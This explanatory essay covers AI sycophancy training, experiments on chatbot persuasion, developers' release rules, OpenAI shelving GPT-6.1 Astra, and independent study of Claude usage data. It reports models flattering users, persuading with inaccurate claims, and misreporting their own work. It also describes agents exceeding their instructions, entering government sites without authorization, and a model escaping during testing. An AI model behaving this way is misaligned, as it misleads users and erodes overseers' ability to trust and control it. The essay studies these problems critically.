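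Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back more often in relationship conversations (21%) than in other domains (15% on average). Anthropic suggests that staying neutral under pressure is harder for Claude because it has learned to be helpful and empathetic and hears only one side of the story.

But pushback explains very little of the difference between topics. If it had the same effect everywhere, the sycophancy rate would be about 11% in relationship conversations and about 10% in the others, but the actual rates were 25% and roughly 7%. Something else about relationship conversations must matter more, and one-sided stories are an obvious candidate. The grading also creates part of the gap between 18% and 9%, because Claude can only fail to keep its position under challenge if someone challenges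 it.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to invent scenarios. Suppose a user named Leila complains that her brother has ignored three messages about their mother's birthday. Claude suggests that he may be busy. Leila replies that Claude doesn't know him and lists every family occasion he has missed since 2019. Her reply contains two of the triggers the researchers identified: she criticizes Claude's first assessment and gives a lot of one-sided detail. Because the scenarios are invented, Anthropic can produce as many as it needs without training on anyone's private conversations.

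Claude then writes two answers to each scenario. One might tell Leila that her brother clearly doesn't care about the family. The other might say that the pattern sounds hurtful, note that his reasons are unknown, and suggest that she call him. A separate copy of Claude grades how well the answers follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's detailed account of its intentions for Claude's values and behavior (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). The post doesn't describe what happens after grading, but in this kind of training the developer normally adjusts the model to make answers like the better one more likely.

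The grade doesn't depend on whether Leila would have liked the answer, which is an advantage because users often give high ratings to conversations that may mislead them. But it also means the training can only be as good as the grader's interpretation of the constitution. For example, a grader that rewarded any mention of the brother's point of view could teach Claude to add a stock sentence about hearing both sides and then agree with Leila.

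Anthropic says in its post that the research shaped the training of both models, but it doesn't give dates for the steps in between. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, so at least some of the April conversations were too late to influence it. Anthropic may have used the March conversations or an earlier run of the same analysis.

### The stress test

To test whether the new models had improved, the researchers used real conversations in which people had asked for guidance and earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through Claude's feedback button. The researchers gave a new model part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling, and graded what it wrote next. This is harder than starting a new conversation because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. Anthropic had already used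 prefilling to test how its models respond to people struggling with their mental health.

Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance. Mythos Preview also did better, and both models improved on personal guidance overall. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

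These results don't show how often the new models flatter people in ordinary use. Only some users press the feedback button, and the researchers chose difficult cases. The selection may also favor newer models, because the test consists of conversations in which older models were sycophantic. A new model that was just as sycophantic, but in different situations, would look less sycophantic than it was.

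### What caused the improvement

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much the new training data contributed, because it had no comparison model trained without the data. Opus 4.7 followed Opus 4.6 by ten weeks, and many other things changed in between. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) documents that the standing instructions for Claude.ai also changed. Small changes in instructions can affect sycophancy. Researchers at Stanford made a model more critical by telling it to begin with the words "wait a minute" (Stanford University, 2026). The revised instructions could explain part of the result only if the stress test included them, which the post doesn't specify.

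The improvement on topics other than relationships is hard to interpret. Anthropic describes it as the relationship training carrying over to other domains. That is possible, since holding a position under pressure is much the same skill on any topic. But an unrelated change that made Opus 4.7 less sycophantic in general would also have improved the results on every topic. A much larger gain on relationships than on other topics would have been better evidence that the new data caused the improvement.

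Claude models also did most of the grading. One graded the original conversations, another graded the training answers, and the researchers used automated graders to evaluate the results. They checked a small number of grades by hand, using conversations that users had permitted them to read. If the graders all miss the same flaws, a model could learn to give answers with those flaws in training and still score well on the test.

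Anthropic could settle most of this with an experiment that finishes training the same partly trained model twice. One copy would get the relationship scenarios, the other would get the same amount of unrelated material, and every other step would be identical. Anthropic would repeat this several times, because training runs differ by chance. Both versions would then answer new conversations that had not been selected because an older model failed on them. This would cost less than training two models from scratch, but it would still be expensive for a company trying to release a model quickly.

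People, rather than Claude, should judge at least some of the answers without knowing which version wrote them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire that measures uncritical agreement separately from obsequiousness and excitement. In one experiment, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, which is a very large difference. Two versions of Claude would probably differ much less, so comparing them would take many more raters. To find out whether the training helped anyone, Anthropic would also have to assign willing users to one version or the other and ask them some weeks later what they had done.

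### Whether less flattery means better advice

Less sycophancy doesn't guarantee better advice. If a woman says that her partner hit her and Claude keeps asking her to consider his side, Claude is resisting her account but giving terrible advice. A model that stubbornly defends a mistake would also do well on one of the grader's four criteria. Experiments on people give a better idea of what flattery does and what removing it might achieve.

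In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. When the models took a position, they said the user was not at fault 51% of the time.

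They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The effects were larger in an experiment where another 804 people read about invented conflicts. Both experiments measured intentions, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologize. Some participants who discussed real conflicts may also have been in the right.

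In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The three groups with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different. The researchers linked the drop in satisfaction to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did.

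Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 participants, complicates the case for simply removing flattery. A single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral model. This seems to conflict with the Stanford results, but the studies made different comparisons. In the Stanford experiment with invented conflicts, the non-sycophantic answers agreed with the public verdict that the person seeking advice was in the wrong, whereas a neutral model presents several views and takes no side. So people in the Stanford experiment may have been more willing to apologize partly because they heard a good reason to. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in the transcripts, where the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's perspective.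 The studies also asked about somewhat different things, so this explanation needs a direct test.

If this is right, a developer should want Claude to bring up what Leila's brother might be thinking, not just decline to condemn him. Anthropic's training may teach Claude to do this, since it grades answers against the whole constitution, but the test Anthropic published measures only sycophancy.

Users may not welcome either kind of improvement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

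#### How often people act on it

The quality of the advice matters more if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had talked about a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was still above 60% when the stakes were high.

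These numbers are self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed advice. Much of the 75% may therefore reflect suggestions that were easy to follow, or a tendency to say yes when a researcher asks. The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence that people take personal advice from a chatbot seriously.

The advice did little for participants' wellbeing. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups were about the same. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether the advice was better than none. General wellbeing is also an imprecise measure of advice, because someone who gets sound help with a dispute at work may be better off without being any happier three weeks later.

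The institute's safeguards make the trial a poor guide to how safe such advice is in general. A second model checked each reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between a conversation's overall sycophancy and whether participants followed the advice, but in a later exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to follow it when the model had flattered them. This correlation may not be causal, since people who invite flattery may also be readier to take advice.

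Repeated use may have effects that grading single answers would not capture. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships every day for five days. How close people felt to the model depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it knew anything about them. The researchers also found that asking AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people. In a pilot, they noticed the model escalating the emotional tone of conversations and rewrote its instructions before the main trial. A model could do this without agreeing with the user, so a test for sycophancy could easily miss it.

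Anthropic cites the British trial in its discussion of high-stakes questions, such as those about immigration, infant care and debt. Some people told Claude they were asking because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. Claude usually recommends human help in these cases, which is of limited use to people who can't get it. Anthropic plans to create tests for high-stakes topics and to interview people after they receive guidance. Only 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but others may have done so without telling Claude.

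### What later system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 gave the model top marks for avoiding both sycophancy and the encouragement of users' delusions, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). The model also scored much better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. These results make the improvement in the stress test more believable, although Anthropic ran these tests too.

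Anthropic's May 28 *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports improvements over Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and includes a test of how well the model follows its constitution. Neither this card nor the September 1 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on personal guidance, so readers can't track the relationship results from one model to the next.

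The cards do cover related behavior, with mixed results. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the instructions on Claude.ai. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". That pressure came from requests in system prompts to state things the model knew to be false. A user arguing about a partner applies a very different kind of pressure, and a model might give in to one kind but not the other.

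The best public sign that the improvement has lasted is the drop in markedly sycophantic replies in Anthropic's wellbeing study. The study used real conversations rather than test cases, but its participants were volunteers, and the relationship scenarios may account for only part of the drop.

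## Persuasion and the rules for release

Of the social effects of AI, persuasion has come closest to being a formal reason for developers to hold back a model. OpenAI's first release framework covered it in 2023, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a related category that September. In December, Science and Nature published large experiments in which chatbots changed people's political opinions.

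### How far chatbots move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models and rated it again. The researchers used 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and told the model which side to argue for. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

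The average chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made a model persuasive. They also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

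| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 points | Larger models were more accurate if post-training was the same |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness (open models) | +2.32 points | Share fell by 2.2 points |
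| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 points | Share fell from 78% to 62% for the March GPT-4o |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.43 points | – |

Tailoring replies to personal information never added more than a point to their persuasive effect, though many people had feared that chatbots would persuade this way. Post-training mattered much more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model that works like a preference model, except that it predicts how far a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, they used the reply it scored highest out of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

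The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference between them must come largely from OpenAI's later training. That difference exceeded the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The March version also appears to be the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering update in April. So an ordinary product update made ChatGPT's main model more persuasive and less accurate, and OpenAI announced neither change.

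The most persuasive models made many checkable claims. When the March GPT-4o was instructed to use evidence, it made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned instructions rather than numbers of claims, so something else about the instructions could explain part of the effect. But the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

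False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For a chatbot that combined the most persuasive features, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

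In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the three national elections, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, people moved about 10 points toward a candidate they had opposed. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

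The US effect may be smaller because Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, though the experiments didn't test this. The models again relied mainly on facts, and made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the right. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a Nature commentary, Vargiu and Nai warn that such uneven errors can come from gaps in models' knowledge, even in models instructed to be truthful.

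*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. However, they were all typing, and a model can produce a page of evidence while a debater writes a sentence, so the result may not apply to a televised debate or a conversation on someone's doorstep.

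### From a survey to an election

An average shift of 4 points can result from very different changes. Everyone might move from 30 to 34, which would change hardly any votes, or one person in ten might move from 30 to 70 while the rest stay put, which could change a good many.

Suppose voters are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100 and each switches candidates when they cross 50. If everyone who talks with a chatbot moves 4 points in the same direction, 4% of them will switch. If one voter in twenty has such a conversation, 0.2% of the electorate will switch. A month later, with a third of the effect left, the share is less than 0.1%. Voters in a presidential election are usually clustered near the ends of the scale, so the real share would probably be smaller. Some elections are close enough for this to matter, but the other side can use chatbots too.

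The least realistic part of the experiments is that every participant talked with the AI. Participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a study, voters can end such a conversation or never start it. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit on their findings, because long conversations full of evidence were the most persuasive and may be the hardest to get people to have. Their participants averaged seven turns when two would have earned the fee, which suggests some real interest, but people who sign up for surveys may be unusually patient.

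Participants may also have changed their ratings because they could tell what the researchers expected. This explanation is less plausible for the part of the effect that lasted a month.

Surveys could also underestimate the effect. People may trust a chatbot they use every day more than a stranger's, and they may ask it about politics many times before an election. Experiments with a single conversation can't measure the effects of this trust and repetition. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually find for video advertisements, which campaigns spend heavily on, but campaigns can show advertisements to people who never asked to see them.

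### How the rules treat persuasion

Developers of the most advanced models publish frameworks that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards or prevent a release. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded each risk from "low" to "critical" and could release a model only if every grade was "medium" or lower after safeguards, so a model's persuasiveness alone could have prevented its release.

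OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those harms must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse such as influence operations, and its Model Spec. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labeling where content comes from.

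Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be reclassifying persuasion from a core risk to a matter for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was treating persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem, and that it would not stay that way as models improved. The experiments fit OpenAI's description better for now, since most of the effect faded within a month. But they tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the study of expert debaters somewhat supports Mowshowitz's expectation that persuasive ability will keep growing.

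OpenAI has since had to return to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law. The document lists "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because it considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

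Monitoring can catch coordinated campaigns that a test before release would miss, much as Clio caught the spam network. But OpenAI can't tell from its logs whether an ordinary user's opinions are changing, and it can't monitor a small open model that someone trains to persuade and runs on a laptop.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The causes were its Astra model's hacking ability and an unreleased model's escape during testing, neither of which involved persuasion.

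#### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of April 17, 2026) sets a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, if severe, large-scale harm could reasonably be expected to follow. Google labels this level exploratory. If a model came close to the threshold, Google would analyze the risk and prepare a response. If a model reached it, Google would need safeguards and a documented argument that they were adequate, and a governance body would have to approve any release outside the company.

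Google recommends only fairly modest protection against theft for a model at this level, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly than other kinds of misuse and that society can defend itself. The April version also introduced lower thresholds, for significant but not severe harm, for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. A chatbot that shifts opinions by a few points would very probably fall short of the severe level, so it would not reach any threshold in the current rules.

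Google can also consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, because another release would then add little risk. This reasoning has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2019 comparison of the full GPT-2 with the version already released, since many small increases in risk can add up across the industry.

Google DeepMind has done more than its competitors to turn the threshold into a test. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, a model steered less explicitly, or material without AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave people a chance to act, for instance by making a simulated investment. They also counted how often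 the model tried manipulative tactics, and found that it did so most often when explicitly instructed to.

The model was least effective on health, where participants chose between dietary supplements, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A company would therefore have to test each subject it cared about. Google has used these methods on Gemini 3 Pro, which it released. Research on people has thus become part of a developer's testing, though there is no public sign that the results delayed or changed the model.

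#### Anthropic and the EU code

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused on dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but left persuasion out of its commitments because it was not yet well enough understood. That position was reasonable before the large experiments but is harder to defend now, at least for short-term effects on opinion.

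The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories should release a model only if they judge these risks acceptable, and they should generally define measurable tiers for making that judgment.

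The code is broader than the companies' own frameworks because the law behind it defines risk differently. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can be a serious negative effect on fundamental rights or on "society as a whole", even if no one dies. OpenAI, in its governance framework, gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An election swung by chatbots would not fit that example, because it would not be a single incident and no one would have died.

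### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete harder tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that, compared with the previous model, it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It also sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

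The timing may have made the decision easier. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorization. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) also reports that technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Still, OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of test results, which developers rarely do.

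Those results came from alignment tests. To find out whether a model is honest about its work, testers can give it a task, record what it does and compare the record with its report. They don't need members of the public and can repeat the test on every new version. People also largely agree on how the model should behave, since almost no one wants a coding agent that lies about whether it tested its code.

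Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI has not published a figure for that bar. OpenAI appears to have compared the model with the previous one and then judged how much decline was too much. The decision did not depend on the model reaching a catastrophic level of capability.

OpenAI does use capability thresholds elsewhere. Earlier that month, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding required stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release.

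### Could a threshold cover social effects?

A threshold works well for hacking because if Astra can break into a well-protected system in a test, it can probably break into a similar one elsewhere, and a single attack could do enormous damage before anyone could respond. The effect of a persuasive chatbot, by contrast, depends on who talks to it, for how long, about what, and what else they hear. The harm builds up over many conversations, none of them alarming on its own, and a developer has more time to notice the problem and replace the model.

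Persuasion is also often good, as when a chatbot uses accurate evidence to convince someone to take a medicine they need. King separates rational persuasion from manipulation, which exploits people's weaknesses to lead them into harmful choices. A simple limit on how far a model may move opinions would also penalize clear explanation, because the most effective technique in the political experiments was to offer plenty of facts.

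OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a way to avoid some of these difficulties. A developer could compare each model with an earlier one and hold it back if it had become markedly worse, without first deciding what level of persuasion would be catastrophic. It could start with accuracy, by asking both models to argue for the same political positions and checking their claims. This test needs no human participants, and it would very likely have detected the 12.5-point drop between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI has already promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, so a rule against becoming less truthful in political arguments would be a small addition.

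Measuring opinions takes more work but is feasible. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two models needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² people per model, where s is the standard deviation of people's responses and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. If s is 20 points, detecting a difference of 3.5 points takes about 520 people per model. An online recruitment service can find that many within days. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 6,400 people per model, which is expensive to repeat for every update and every subject.

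To catch a gradual rise over many releases, the developer would also need to compare each new model with the same older one. Experiments can't determine how large a change is acceptable, so the developer would still have to decide that.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI was probably right to hold back the model but objects that a private company should not make that decision. The objection is even stronger for political persuasion. A company that decides how much its chatbot may sway voters on taxes or immigration is making a political choice, and it has a stake in some of the laws those voters will influence. The EU code requires signatories to justify their judgments to a regulator but lets them propose their own thresholds.

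## Outside access to usage data

Most of what anyone knows about how people use chatbots comes from the companies that sell them. A developer holds the conversations and decides which questions to study and which results to publish. Even if every published figure is accurate, the selection can mislead readers. Suppose a company finishes ten studies of its chatbot, five showing benefits and five showing harm, and publishes all five on benefits but only one on harm. Readers would have no way of knowing that the other four studies exist, so the evidence would look much more favorable than it is.

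### The dispute at OpenAI

Former staff have accused OpenAI of something similar. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's study of ChatGPT use, left in September 2025, the month the study came out. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the economic research team left. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* links the departures to a growing reluctance to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy.

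OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and societal impacts. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. Neither statement addresses whether OpenAI held back particular findings. The hire was also not a response to Cunningham's complaint, since Fortune (2024) had reported the transfer of economic research to the chief economist almost a year earlier, when OpenAI disbanded Miles Brundage's team.

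Outsiders can't easily check the accusation, which rests on accounts from departing employees and unnamed sources. OpenAI has published some uncomfortable figures, such as its October 2025 estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. But it published them while announcing a model that handled conversations with distressed users better. A company may find it harder to publish evidence of a problem it can't fix with an update, such as job losses.

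### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. The groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models; Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab; and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

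The work began in February. Each group wrote a proposal and a list of facets, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped phrase the facets so that Clio could run them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations from April and May for each group. The conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received only counts, cluster names and descriptions. They then had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first draft.

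All the conversations came from individual accounts, so the studies left out companies that use Claude through business plans or the API. METR's sample came from Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It covered the weeks around a model release, so that METR could compare usage before and after.

The contracts gave Anthropic four grounds for review: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic otherwise had no say in the findings, and the groups could publish results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the drafts and says these concerned descriptions of how Clio works.

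#### Trial runs on public chats

The outside groups couldn't revise their questions over many runs the way Anthropic's own researchers do, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practiced on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how the Stanford group did this. For each facet, the researchers labeled 10 WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels matched 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten. This is a weak test, because they had adjusted the instructions to fit those same conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%.

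The group also ran its facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. It measured the variation with normalized entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly across the categories. The facet for how much was at stake in a task scored 0.75. But a model that picked categories at random would score close to 1, so a high score is not evidence that the answers are correct.

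WildChat was poorly suited to testing questions before running them on Claude's traffic, because its users lean towards casual and creative requests. Suppose researchers want a facet that rates how much damage a mistake would do. If most of the test conversations are stories and riddles, the rating is nearly always "very little", and the researchers learn almost nothing about how Claude will rate a half-finished employment contract. Some of the groups' questions gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, and no one could read the conversations to find out why.

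#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic staff read every cluster before handing over the results, and altered or removed a few:

| Group | Subject of study | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Time saved by coding agents | 1.8% | 2.96% |

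These figures cover only clusters from open-ended questions, and they leave out one of Oxford's facets, which Anthropic discarded because its prompt was badly worded. Anthropic says it gave the groups a reason for each change. It also says it withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards but shared most other evidence of misuse. Shao and colleagues instead describe the removed material as conversations that did not comply with Anthropic's usage policies. The difference matters for anyone studying misuse, because on Anthropic's account most of the misuse is still in the data. Removals of this size are very unlikely to overturn a finding about most users, but they could completely hide a rare practice.

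### What the outside groups found

Consequential tasks appeared in about 37% of the 249,834 Claude conversations in the Stanford study. Claude found no task with clear stakes in 34% of the conversations, and 56% of the rest involved consequential tasks. Anthropic's summary of the study overstates the share by saying that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks.

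The "consequential" category, 44% of the tasks assessed, is also broad and includes a carefully worded email to a client or a quarterly report for managers. Another 12% of tasks (about 8% of all conversations) were "high-stakes", such as a regulatory filing or a contract with legal liability. Both figures are still notable, because earlier research suggested that people mostly give AI tasks for which they are less accountable. But the facet rates the task, not how much of it Claude did, so someone who only asked what one clause of a contract meant might be counted as delegating high-stakes work.

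In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted, while Claude worked largely alone in 18%. Users appear more in control here than in Anthropic's own Economic Index in January 2026, when augmentation made up just over half of chats. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. On the Stanford scale, Claude worked largely alone in 59% of conversations about creating slide decks but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. A patient who asks ten questions and then does whatever Claude recommends would probably count as leading, but in Anthropic's disempowerment study that patient would be a greater concern than someone who lets Claude make the slides.

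People used Claude's output unchanged less often when more was at stake, in 13% of high-stakes tasks compared with 21% of the most trivial ones. They reworked the output in 60% of consequential tasks but only 52% of high-stakes tasks, where more of them mainly asked for explanations. When presenting the result, Shao and colleagues suggest that users examine output most closely before relying on it for high-stakes work, but they warn in their conclusion that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Reading a few hundred of the conversations might show which interpretation is right, but the pilot didn't allow it.

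The paper also reports that Claude actively taught users in 67% of conversations, but this figure excludes the 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. The share of all conversations is 47%. Claude taught at similar rates in the 19 countries with enough data. In countries whose governments were better prepared for AI, users more often sought to understand the answers (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used them directly (−0.46). With only 19 countries, a few unusual ones could produce such correlations, and people in different countries may also bring different tasks.

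About half of all conversations hit an obstacle, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. When users responded by challenging Claude's reasoning, the outcome was productive 81.5% of the time. People who can spot a flaw in its reasoning may already know the subject well, so this doesn't necessarily mean a beginner would benefit from challenging Claude more often.

#### Oxford and METR

The Oxford and METR papers do not appear to have been published. In early December 2026, Anthropic's post still described both as unfinished, and METR's *Notes* page listed nothing from the pilot up to mid-November. Only the early results in Anthropic's post are available.

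The Oxford group found that Claude tended to be warmer when users were more positive, and to refuse or disagree more when users pushed back. A cheerful user may draw a warm reply, or a warm reply may cheer the user up, and the study can't separate the two. The group also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another much as they were in a separate study of web browsing.

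METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared the estimates with the time people actually spent. To check the method, METR had Claude estimate times for tasks from an earlier study of developers, and the estimates correlated with the known times. However, estimates can correlate perfectly with the real times and still be wrong, for example if Claude always guessed twice the true time. Comparisons between models are safer, because an error that affects both equally would cancel out.

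### The privacy audit

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, whose researchers had two weeks to try to extract private information. Anthropic defined four kinds of harm for them to look for:

- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, such as a bankruptcy
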